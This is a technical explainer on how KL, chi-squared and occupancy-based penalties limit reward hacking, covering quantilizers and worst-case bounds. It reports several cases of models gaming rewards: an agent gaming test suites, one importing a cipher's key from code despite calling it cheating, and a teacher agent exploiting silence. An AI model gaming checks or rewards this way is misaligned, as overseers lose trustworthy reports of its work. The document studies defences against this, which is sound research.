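With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with ever less KL divergence by seeking more extreme scores less often. With the exponential tail, the KL divergence required settles at one nat per point of reward, so the penalty outweighs the gain only when λ is above 1. An exponential tail counts as light, but the average of e^(Δr/λ) is infinite here if λ is 1 or less. A floor exists at every λ only if large errors get rarer faster than any exponential, as they do in a normal distribution.

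"Catastrophic" in the paper's title means only that training achieves nothing. A policy this close to the reference policy also does little new harm if harm is light-tailed. If harm were heavy-tailed, the same construction would give a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and an arbitrarily bad average outcome. Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness remains if the penalty instead compares how often the two policies visit each state.

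### When light tails are enough

The outcome is much better if true reward and error are independent and both have light enough tails. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/λ). Since the proxy reward r is the true reward plus the error, this factor is the product of one factor for true reward and one for error. When the two are independent, training therefore shifts the distribution of true reward exactly as far as it would with a perfect reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

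Independence matters more than it may seem. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except for middling responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is then unbiased at every level of quality and has light tails. But nearly all responses with extreme scores are middling ones that got lucky, so as the penalty weakens, the average true reward levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues use this example for a policy that keeps only responses above a threshold. They give the limit as 0, but it is 1 there too.)

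To see how rewards are distributed in practice, they examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal for the small model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's rewards for random tokens could have had a light or a heavy tail.

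Random samples rarely contain the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text, but Llama's probability of writing it is about e^(−1340). The KL penalty works well against an exploit like this, because a policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in average reward and have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could always answer with one of Llama's best 1 in 630,000 responses.

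Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered very little of a space of more than 10^2000 sequences. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice probably depend on true reward, and suggest this is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall under optimization. The theorems also don't imply that training would find the policies with near-zero KL divergence, which are only one of many families that score well.

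Developers can cap the reward to remove the incentive to seek extreme scores. But the cap introduces a new error when the stakes themselves have heavy tails. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid the largest losses.

### A hack the reference model already knows

Even a moderate reward error defeats the KL penalty if the model already exploits that error occasionally. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check such as a test suite or an answer key replaces the reward model. The score is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, in which case no response can be overrated by more than 1 point.

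Suppose a coding agent's reference policy games the tests 1% of the time. A new policy can game them every time by making each of these responses 100 times as likely and dropping the rest. Its KL divergence from the reference is then log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while the reward can rise by as much as 1.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy verifiable rewards, gives a formula that extends this to a policy that games the tests only some of the time. The formula splits the KL divergence into three terms, one for the change in how often the policy games the tests, one for changes in the distribution of gaming responses, and one for changes in the distribution of all other responses. The last two terms are zero if the policy keeps the reference policy's proportions within each group. In that case, raising the gaming rate from 1% to 50% gives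 a KL divergence of 1.6 nats.

Penalties used in practice are about this weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common strength in RLVR and treats 1 as a severe stress test. Lambert reports a fixed value of 0.05 in the training library open-instruct, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 to train a language model on school mathematics.

If only the hack earns a reward and its reference probability is p, a formula in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives the rate at which the best policy uses it:

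$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\lambda}}$$

| λ | Hack starts at 1% | Starts at one in a million | Starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Under the adversarial interpretation, a KL penalty with λ = 0.04 assumes that the proxy reward overrates a behaviour with a reference probability of 1% by at most 0.18. But the proxy overrates a successful hack of the tests by 1 point.

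When honest solutions also pass, the best policy keeps honest and dishonest passes in the same proportion as the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and games it 1% of the time, training at a small λ gives about 91% honest solutions and 9% hacks. On a harder problem, where the honest success rate is 0.1% and the gaming rate is still 1%, the shares reverse. The penalty therefore gives the least protection on the tasks the model finds hardest.

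Actual training may not preserve these proportions, because a language model usually can't represent the ideal policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that a small λ then favors policies that concentrate on a few passing responses, which are easy to learn. In a toy experiment, a sequence of three symbols passed if the first and last matched, but the model could base each symbol only on the one before it. At λ = 0.1, the model put 97% of its probability on one of the nine passing sequences. A trick that works on many tasks might be easier to learn than many different honest solutions, though the experiment didn't test that.

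Some exploits also change only a small part of a response. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model can gain most of this reward by always giving the same final answer. Its reasoning can stay the same, even if it no longer supports that answer, so the model incurs a KL penalty only on the answer's few tokens.

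Weak checks are common enough for this to matter. Ivison, Yin and colleagues report in *Tmax* (2026) that a language model judged 76.4% of their 14,601 original terminal tasks to have checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 10.9% to leak the answer. They repaired most of these tasks and dropped the ones they couldn't. Training on the repaired set raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of terminal tasks to 65.6%, compared with 59.8% for the original set.

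A light review still found two clear hacks by the trained model. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the key from the cipher's code, and it called this cheating in its reasoning before submitting the result. Both attempts scored zero, so the benchmark's checks worked.

### An imitator can't rule out what it has never seen

The KL penalty for a behaviour depends on the behaviour's probability under the reference policy, which for a language model is an imitation of people. An imitator can give significant probability to things those people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can therefore stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people.

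Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01. A policy that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

The main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator. It gives a starting weight to every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, and that weight halves with each extra bit in the hypothesis's shortest program.

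1. Take any hypothesis that fits the person's behaviour so far. It has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and from then on predicts a policy that earns close to the maximum reward.
2. The twin's program is n bits longer, where n depends on how simply one can describe the event and the reward. Nothing observed so far distinguishes the twins, so the second keeps at least 2^(−n) of the first one's weight.
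3. Once the event occurs, an agent can therefore switch to the high-reward policy for at most n bits of KL divergence, or 0.69n nats.

If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the switch adds at most 14 nats to the KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life. At λ = 0.04, that is a one-time penalty of 0.55. More training data hardly helps, because the agent only needs a new event that is simple to describe, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

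Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model also assigns simple behaviour a non-negligible probability. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

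The agent, playing a teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence gave a steady reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the reference model, Mixtral, also predicted more silence. A KL budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. When a language model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

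In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although its KL divergence per token was lower. Averaging the KL divergence over tokens can therefore make a drastic change look small. Cohen and colleagues had used a budget because they couldn't find a penalty strength that worked. The usual kind of penalty stopped making a difference once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to avoid this problem kept the agent from learning anything.

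The proposed remedy is to use a *pessimistic* imitator as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help with the probability left over. A theorem shows that, with high probability, any policy is at least as far from this imitator as from the person, so limiting the first distance also limits the second. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, even approximately, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help. But the theorem would rule out actions that the person never takes, which a penalty toward an ordinary imitator can't do.

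### Low training error doesn't mean low risk

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data similar to its training data. The KL penalty's floor depends instead on an exponential average, and the two averages can differ greatly.

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a million times. That response has a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives it 1. All other responses have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The average error is two millionths. But at λ = 0.05, the exponential average is about 200 billion, and the policy that maximizes the reward model's score minus the KL penalty gives the harmful response 99.8% of the time.

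*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas Fluri, summarizes general results of this kind from a 2025 paper Fluri wrote with Leon Lang and others. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with a small enough average error on it leads to a policy with low *regret*, meaning it earns nearly as much true reward as possible. Any distribution that covers all behaviour is safe if the permitted error is small enough, with or without regularization. But at least without regularization, the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest behaviour in the data, so it is impossibly small for a realistic task.

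For any fixed level of error, many realistic distributions are unsafe because a bad policy may rely on behaviour that the data hardly covers, and a reward model can badly overrate this behaviour with little effect on its average error. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in ordinary wording but will answer them with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers are so rare in the training data that a reward model could give them the highest score and lose almost no accuracy.

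RLHF with a KL penalty can still produce a policy with high regret, even when the reward model predicts people's choices almost perfectly. Fluri and colleagues prove this for reward models that learn from comparisons between the reference policy's own responses, provided every prompt has some bad response that the reference policy gives rarely enough. As a response's probability p under the reference policy falls, the reward model's error on that response can grow in proportion to 1/p without raising the average error, while the penalty for always giving the response grows only as log(1/p).

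These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could fit the data, but they don't show that training would produce one. Neural networks often generalize better than worst-case theory suggests. Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes use.

Theory that reaches more optimistic conclusions assumes more about the errors. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner whose reward models are too simple to represent the true reward, however much data it collects. The learner tries responses, observes noisy rewards, and favors responses it is still uncertain about. For single decisions, the paper bounds the learner's total shortfall relative to the best KL-regularized policy for the true reward, and the bound includes a term for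 the misspecification.

Their measure of misspecification is the best available reward model's largest error over all prompts and responses. In the example above, this would be 2 instead of two millionths. The main guarantees also require the learner to know this number in advance. If we knew that no error exceeds ζ, the exponential average could be at most e^(ζ/λ), and the penalty's floor would fall by at most ζ at any λ. But such a limit is hard to establish for responses that nobody has rated.

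### From early stopping to no penalty at all

Long before most of this theory, Gao and colleagues had measured what the penalty does for true reward, with their large reward model standing in for people. They found that during reinforcement learning the true reward followed the curve

$$d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. The curve rises to a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. A KL penalty changed how far along the curve training went but not the curve itself, so its effect on true reward was much like that of stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no more true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

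They warned that the result might depend on their training settings. Their algorithm also limited how fast the policy could move away from its own recent versions, which indirectly restrained it in every run. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to expect a KL penalty to lead training to better responses at a given distance from the starting policy.

A KL limit that suits one method can also be wrong for another. Picking the best of 60,000 responses has a KL divergence of only about 10 nats, while reinforcement learning had a far larger divergence for a similar improvement. The choice of reference policy matters too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mainly proposes a different regularizer, but in one of its RLHF experiments, periodically resetting the reference to the current policy worked better than gradually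 weakening the penalty.

In RLVR, many developers have dropped the KL penalty, mostly for speed and stability. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Some agent developers instead limit drift from the model version that generated the training samples. Ivison and colleagues do this by ignoring tokens on which that version and the current one disagree too much. In their experiments, instability increased when tasks took more than 10 turns and was absent when they took fewer than 5.

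By the penalty calculation, these developers give up little protection against hacks that the model already produces some of the time. At λ = 0.04, the penalty takes at most 0.18 from a hack that starts at 1% probability, and the hack still earns more than 0.8. Dropping the penalty matters more for exploits as improbable as the one found for Starling, which would lose about 54 points at the same λ if the policy always used it. But in reinforcement learning the policy learns from its own samples, so it would hardly ever produce such a sequence.

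Some training recipes keep a KL penalty for stability. When *Target Policy Optimization* trained small models from scratch with a reward only at the end of each task, a standard algorithm collapsed without the penalty, and its error rose during training. The penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the samples, so this is evidence for the newer kind of penalty.

*GUI-Libra* (2026), a recipe for training agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives a reason closer to the original one. It scores individual steps offline, but the goal is for the agent to complete whole tasks online. With a penalty of 0.005, the 7-billion-parameter policies kept more of their variety. Across the trained models, offline scores also tracked online success considerably better when training included a KL penalty. Even a weak penalty may therefore help keep a policy where its proxy is still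 informative, although it is far too small to outweigh the reward gained from a successful hack.

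## What do other distances from the reference policy assume?

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the policy gives a response than the reference policy does, so at common strengths it can't outweigh the reward from a successful hack. Designers can discourage rare behaviour more strongly by using a different measure of distance, such as the chi-squared divergence or a cap on the ratio between new and reference probabilities. Each corresponds to a different limit on the reward error.

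### One error, three limits

Write w(y) for π(y)/π₀(y), the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. As before, Δr(y) is the amount by which the proxy overrates response y. The average error under the new policy is then a weighted average over the reference policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,\Delta r]$$

The adversary tries to make this average as large as possible. Under a KL penalty, it must keep the exponential average of the error within a limit. The designer could instead assume that the errors average zero over the reference policy's responses and that their mean square is at most σ².

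1. Because the errors average zero, we can subtract 1 from every ratio without changing the result, so the average error is also the reference-weighted average of (w − 1)Δr.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of w − 1 times the root mean square of Δr. The second factor is at most σ.
3. The mean square of w − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. Multiplied out, it is the reference-weighted average of w², minus 1, and that average equals the new policy's average of w.

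The worst average error is therefore σ√χ²(π‖π₀), which the adversary reaches by making each error proportional to w − 1. Namkoong and Duchi used the same inequality for an adversary that reweights fixed losses, whereas here training sets the weights and the adversary chooses the errors.

For the ratio cap, suppose the proxy never underrates a response and overrates the reference policy's responses by at most C on average. If no ratio exceeds 1/q, the average error weighted by these ratios is at most C/q, because every error is non-negative and every weight is at most 1/q. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the error on the response with the highest ratio, so the exact penalty is C times that ratio.

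Each limit allows a different maximum error on a response with reference probability p. With chi-squared, p(Δr)² can't exceed σ², so the error is at most σ/√p. (Requiring errors to average zero lowers this slightly.) With the ratio cap, pΔr can't exceed C, so the error is at most C/p. With KL, the maximum was λ log(1/p).

| Reference probability | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
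| 50% | 0.7λ | 1.4σ | 2C |
| 10% | 2.3λ | 3.2σ | 10C |
| 1% | 4.6λ | 10σ | 100C |
| One in a million | 13.8λ | 1,000σ | 1,000,000C |

To compare the columns, which use different units, suppose we choose λ, σ and C so that each method allows for an error of 1 point on behaviour with a reference probability of 10%. For behaviour found once in a million responses, the KL penalty then allows for an error of 6 points, chi-squared for 316 and the ratio cap for 100,000. For behaviour found in half of all responses, KL allows for 0.3 points, chi-squared for 0.45 and the ratio cap for 0.2. Chi-squared and the ratio cap therefore add protection against extrapolation error in rare behaviour, but do little about a bias that many responses share.

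The three distances also lead to differently shaped policies. Under a KL penalty, a response's ratio grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Under a chi-squared penalty, the ratio is zero below some threshold and rises linearly above it. Under a ratio cap, the ratio jumps from zero to 1/q at a threshold and stays there at higher rewards.

The harmful response from the previous section shows how much the choice of distance can matter. Its reference probability was one in a million, and the proxy overrated it by 2 points. With a KL penalty at λ = 0.05, the best policy gave it 99.8% of the time. The proxy's root mean square error in that example is 0.002. With σ set to that value, the chi-squared penalty for always giving the response is about 2, while the gain in proxy reward is 1, so the best policy keeps the response at its reference probability.

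The chi-squared penalty also provides a floor for some heavy-tailed errors for which no KL penalty does, because it requires only that the error have a finite mean square. The ratio cap requires only that the error have a finite mean.

The difficulty is measuring σ. A test on 10,000 of the reference policy's responses would miss the harmful one 99% of the time, and the measured σ would then be zero. The measurement meant to set the penalty can miss any rare error large enough to matter. If the people who grade the test share a bias with the people who trained the reward model, that bias won't contribute to the measured σ either.

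### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the ratio cap into a decision rule called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference behaviour. If the reference policy is equally likely to take any of ten actions and q = 20%, the quantilizer takes each of the two best with probability 50% and never takes the others. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Among all policies with this property, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward, because any other policy moves probability from higher-scoring actions to lower-scoring ones.

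By the calculation above, if some harm is never negative, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, so at most 10 times for q = 10% and 100 times for q = 1%. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. MIRI's example is a trading agent whose reward has no term for market crashes. If human traders would cause a crash once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer that imitates them would cause one at most once in ten thousand decisions.

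*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result as a worst case over hidden rewards. It assumes that the true reward is the stated reward plus an unstated part, and that human demonstrations are good enough for the unstated part to average at least −k across them. The reason for the second assumption is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to show it in the demonstrations. If the unstated part is never positive, the quantilizer has the best worst case.

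The restriction to one sign matters a great deal. Suppose the proxy can also underrate actions by up to c points. The worst average error is then

$$\frac{C}{q}+\frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}$$

With C = 0.01 and q = 1%, this is 1 point if the proxy never underrates anything and 100 points if it can underrate actions by 1 point. The limit applies to an average, so the adversary can offset one enormous overrating by underrating the common actions a little. Carey proves that if underrating has no limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any worst-case guarantee. If only overrating is limited, either plain maximization or plain imitation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

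The other two distances avoid this problem. In the KL budget, an underrated response contributes a number between 0 and its own reference probability, so it frees up little of the budget. In the chi-squared budget, underrating adds to the mean square just as overrating does. A designer who wants to keep the ratio cap can also avoid the problem by bounding the average absolute error.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In another, a car should reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In the third, a pinball game, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Agents trained on the proxy with reinforcement learning exploited it in all three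 tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true reward. But only the 1% quantilizer for the hopping robot did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theory covers only the pinball game, where the unstated reward is never positive, so the experiments support moderate optimization more than they support the theorem.

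A cap also lets the policy do anything within it. If 10% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user and the reward model likes flattery, a 10% quantilizer may flatter every time. According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value, and in repeated games. Repetition is a problem because the ratios multiply. A policy that picks from the top 10% at each of six steps can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as the reference policy would.

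According to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. For single responses, a simple approximation is to draw N responses from the reference policy and return the one with the highest score. This method can return a given response only if it is among the N, and the chance of that is at most N times the response's reference probability. Picking the best of 100 therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a 1% quantilizer.

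### Choosing q from what we know about the proxy

To use Taylor's guarantee, the designer has to know how much expected harm is acceptable and how much the reference policy causes. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen objects that we know neither, and proposes setting q from a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new data of the same kind as its training data. Developers can calculate such a bound from examples they held back from training.

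The simplest case is a bound C on the average size of the reward error. The best worst case then always belongs to a quantilizer. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q has an average proxy reward of 1 − q/2, and the error can take away at most C/q, so the floor is

$$1-\frac q2-\frac Cq$$

The floor is highest at q = √(2C). If C is 0.01, the best choice is the top 14%, with a floor of 0.86. If C is 0.1, it is the top 45%, with a floor of 0.55. A more reliable proxy justifies more selection, and the error bound determines how much.

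Gillen's own version is more general. The proxy is a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and the bound limits how improbable the true rewards are under this distribution, on average over ordinary behaviour. Gillen shifts this measure so that it is never negative, and by the same argument as before, changing the policy can multiply it by at most 1/q. In toy examples, the policy with the best worst case is sometimes a quantilizer and sometimes a rule that also excludes the highest scorers, whose estimates are too noisy to trust.

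The bounds available for neural networks can be loose. Gillen cites one that guarantees an error rate no higher than about 16% for a digit classifier whose true error rate is around 1.8%. In the example above, an error bound nine times too high would make q three times too high. Gillen expects the method to limit a system's abilities severely until developers can learn human values more accurately, and concedes that this would tempt people to bypass it. A generalization bound also gives little useful information about situations with zero probability in the training distribution. Any conclusion about those situations depends entirely on assumptions about which situations resemble each other.

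### Why long tasks need a different distance

So far we have considered policies that produce one response at a time. In a task with many steps, designers can compare how two policies act in each state, or how often they visit each state. The second comparison uses the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action over an episode, with later steps usually counting for less.

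The choice of distance matters because small differences in actions can add up to large differences in outcomes. In a simulation of an insulin pump for patients with type 1 diabetes, the true reward measures health risk, while the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step, each action is almost the same, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, which would rarely happen under the reference policy.

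The chi-squared divergence between two policies' occupancy measures can be much larger than the divergence between their actions. Suppose an agent starts in a good state, and under the reference policy it has a 1% chance at each step of slipping permanently into a bad state. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the agent spends about half its weighted time in each state. Under a policy with a 2% chance of slipping, it spends only a third of its weighted time in the good state. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' actions is 0.01 in the good state and zero in the bad state, but between their occupancy measures it is 0.11. If we reduce both chances of slipping and lengthen the horizon in proportion, the action divergence in the good state shrinks toward zero while the occupancy divergence hardly changes.

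In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used an example of this form to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any such penalty, whatever its scale, there is a task in which some policy raises the penalized score but lowers the true reward. The altered pendulum reward exposed the same weakness in the entropy bonus.

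Their alternative starts by defining a reasonable proxy as a correlated one, meaning that its correlation ρ with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Average speed is such a proxy for short commutes in ordinary traffic. The proxy can still be wrong by any amount on behaviour that the reference policy never shows. A policy optimized for such a proxy is *reward hacking* if it earns less true reward than the reference policy did.

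Let G stand for a policy's gain over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward in question under the reference policy, and let μ be the occupancy measure. The main theorem is

$$G_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\Big(G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\Big)$$

The proof uses the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, with both rewards rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The error is now the proxy minus ρ times the true reward. It has mean 0 and mean square 1 − ρ², which replaces σ². The required penalty per unit of √χ² is therefore 0.87 standard deviations of the proxy when the correlation is 0.5, and half that when it is 0.9.

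Despite the factor 1/ρ, the largest gain the bound can guarantee is smaller for poorer proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues show that it is at most 0.27√χ² when ρ is 0.5 and 0.63√χ² when ρ is 0.9. Training can't always achieve a positive guarantee either. For every ρ between 0 and 1, they construct a task where a better policy exists but the right-hand side never rises above zero.

Developers can't measure ρ directly without the true reward. For a learned reward model, a low mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour implies a high correlation, but this helps only if the error is measured against unbiased ratings.

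### Does the occupancy penalty work?

Nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. They used its output to estimate the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. They call the method ORPO, for occupancy-regularized policy optimization.

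They tested it in five settings: the insulin simulator, a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. Each had a reference policy and a proxy reward that training could exploit. The tomato robot, for example, gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because every tomato looks watered from there. In RLHF, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The researchers tried many penalty strengths and trained five times at each. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength (higher is better).

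| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | as on actions |
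| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

For insulin, the penalties on actions prevented disaster but left patients slightly worse off than the reference policy did. The penalties on occupancy closed most of the gap to training on the true reward, and it made little difference whether the occupancy penalty used KL or chi-squared. But in the tomato world, most of the improvement came only from combining chi-squared with occupancy. On the pandemic task, KL did slightly better than chi-squared when the penalty applied only to states, at −10.24 against −10.68.

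These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A developer with only a proxy couldn't do this, so the penalties may work less well in practice.

The two kinds of penalty are the same when a language model answers a single prompt. The policy doesn't affect the distribution of prompts, so the ratio of occupancy measures equals the ratio of response probabilities. For KL, the penalties are also the same if we treat each token as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because these agents' actions affect what they see next.

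In RLHF, then, the choice was only between KL and chi-squared, and they differed mainly in reliability. In each of the five runs, the chi-squared policy won 52 to 54% of comparisons with the reference policy, as judged by a language model. The KL policies had a slightly lower median win rate, and reward hacking in one run was so severe that the policy won only 12% of comparisons.

Huang and colleagues had proposed a chi-squared penalty for language models earlier in 2024, under the name chi-squared preference optimization. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical, with an algorithm that learns from preference data and is close to direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Such algorithms must be able to work out a response's reward from its probability. Under a KL penalty, the reward is λ times the logarithm of w, plus a constant. If the penalty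 is λ times the chi-squared divergence, without the square root, the reward is 2λw plus a constant for every response that the policy still gives. The policy can therefore express a high reward for a rare response with a much smaller increase in that response's probability than under a KL penalty.

### The exact worst case

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound that holds for every correlated reward, but the true worst case is usually higher than this bound. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) computes the worst case exactly using Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation gives the same formula. The rewards are rescaled as before, g is the proxy gain, and χ² is the divergence between occupancy measures.

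1. Any reward with correlation ρ to the proxy is ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1, and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary can choose only the remainder.
2. The policy's departure from the reference, w − 1, has a part that follows the proxy, with a root mean square of g. The rest has a root mean square of √(χ² − g²).
3. The adversary does the most damage by making the remainder exactly opposed to that rest.

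The worst-case gain in true reward is therefore

$$\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The exact bound penalizes only changes that the proxy doesn't account for, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty applies to every change. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1. For a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, the older bound guarantees a true gain of 0.5 and the exact one 0.8. For a proxy gain of 0.8, they guarantee 0.25 and 0.28. At 0.6, neither guarantees any improvement. Both bounds are positive exactly when the proxy gain g exceeds √(1 − ρ²)√χ², so they certify the same policies as better than the reference. They differ in how much improvement they guarantee, and so in which policy training selects.

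Liu and colleagues compared the two objectives in the same five settings. The worst cases in the table are given in standard deviations and leave out behaviour the reference policy never showed.

| Setting | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: exact objective | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: exact objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
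| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The exact objective improved the worst case in all five settings, and enormously in two. ORPO still earned more true reward in three of the five. Robustness usually involves this tradeoff, since the true reward in these settings isn't the one an adversary would choose.

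However, every worst case in the table is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference. Training also didn't find the best policy for its own objective, because a copy of the reference would have a worst case of exactly zero. Even so, the policies trained with the exact objective had higher true reward than the reference policy in all five settings, which is evidence that the method works there.

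Some of the benefit also came from better estimation. When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator for longer and changed nothing else, ORPO's worst case for insulin improved from −27.5 to −8.8, and in the tomato world it did better than the exact objective.

The results depend heavily on the assumed correlation, ρ. The tomato robot earned between 6.7 and 8.2 with ρ set between 0.2 and 0.6. With ρ set to 0.1, or to 0.7 or more, it earned about 1 or less, well below the reference policy. Liu and colleagues chose ρ by the worst case, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. They suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing is known about the correlation.

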